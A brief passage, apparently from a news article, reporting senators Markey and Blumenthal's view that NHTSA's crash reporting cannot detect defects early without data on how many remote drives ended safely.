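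The public would then have to trust NHTSA to notice a problem. According to Markey and Blumenthal, the agency recently described its crash reporting as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies. But even to detect defects early, NHTSA would need to know how many remote drives ended safely.
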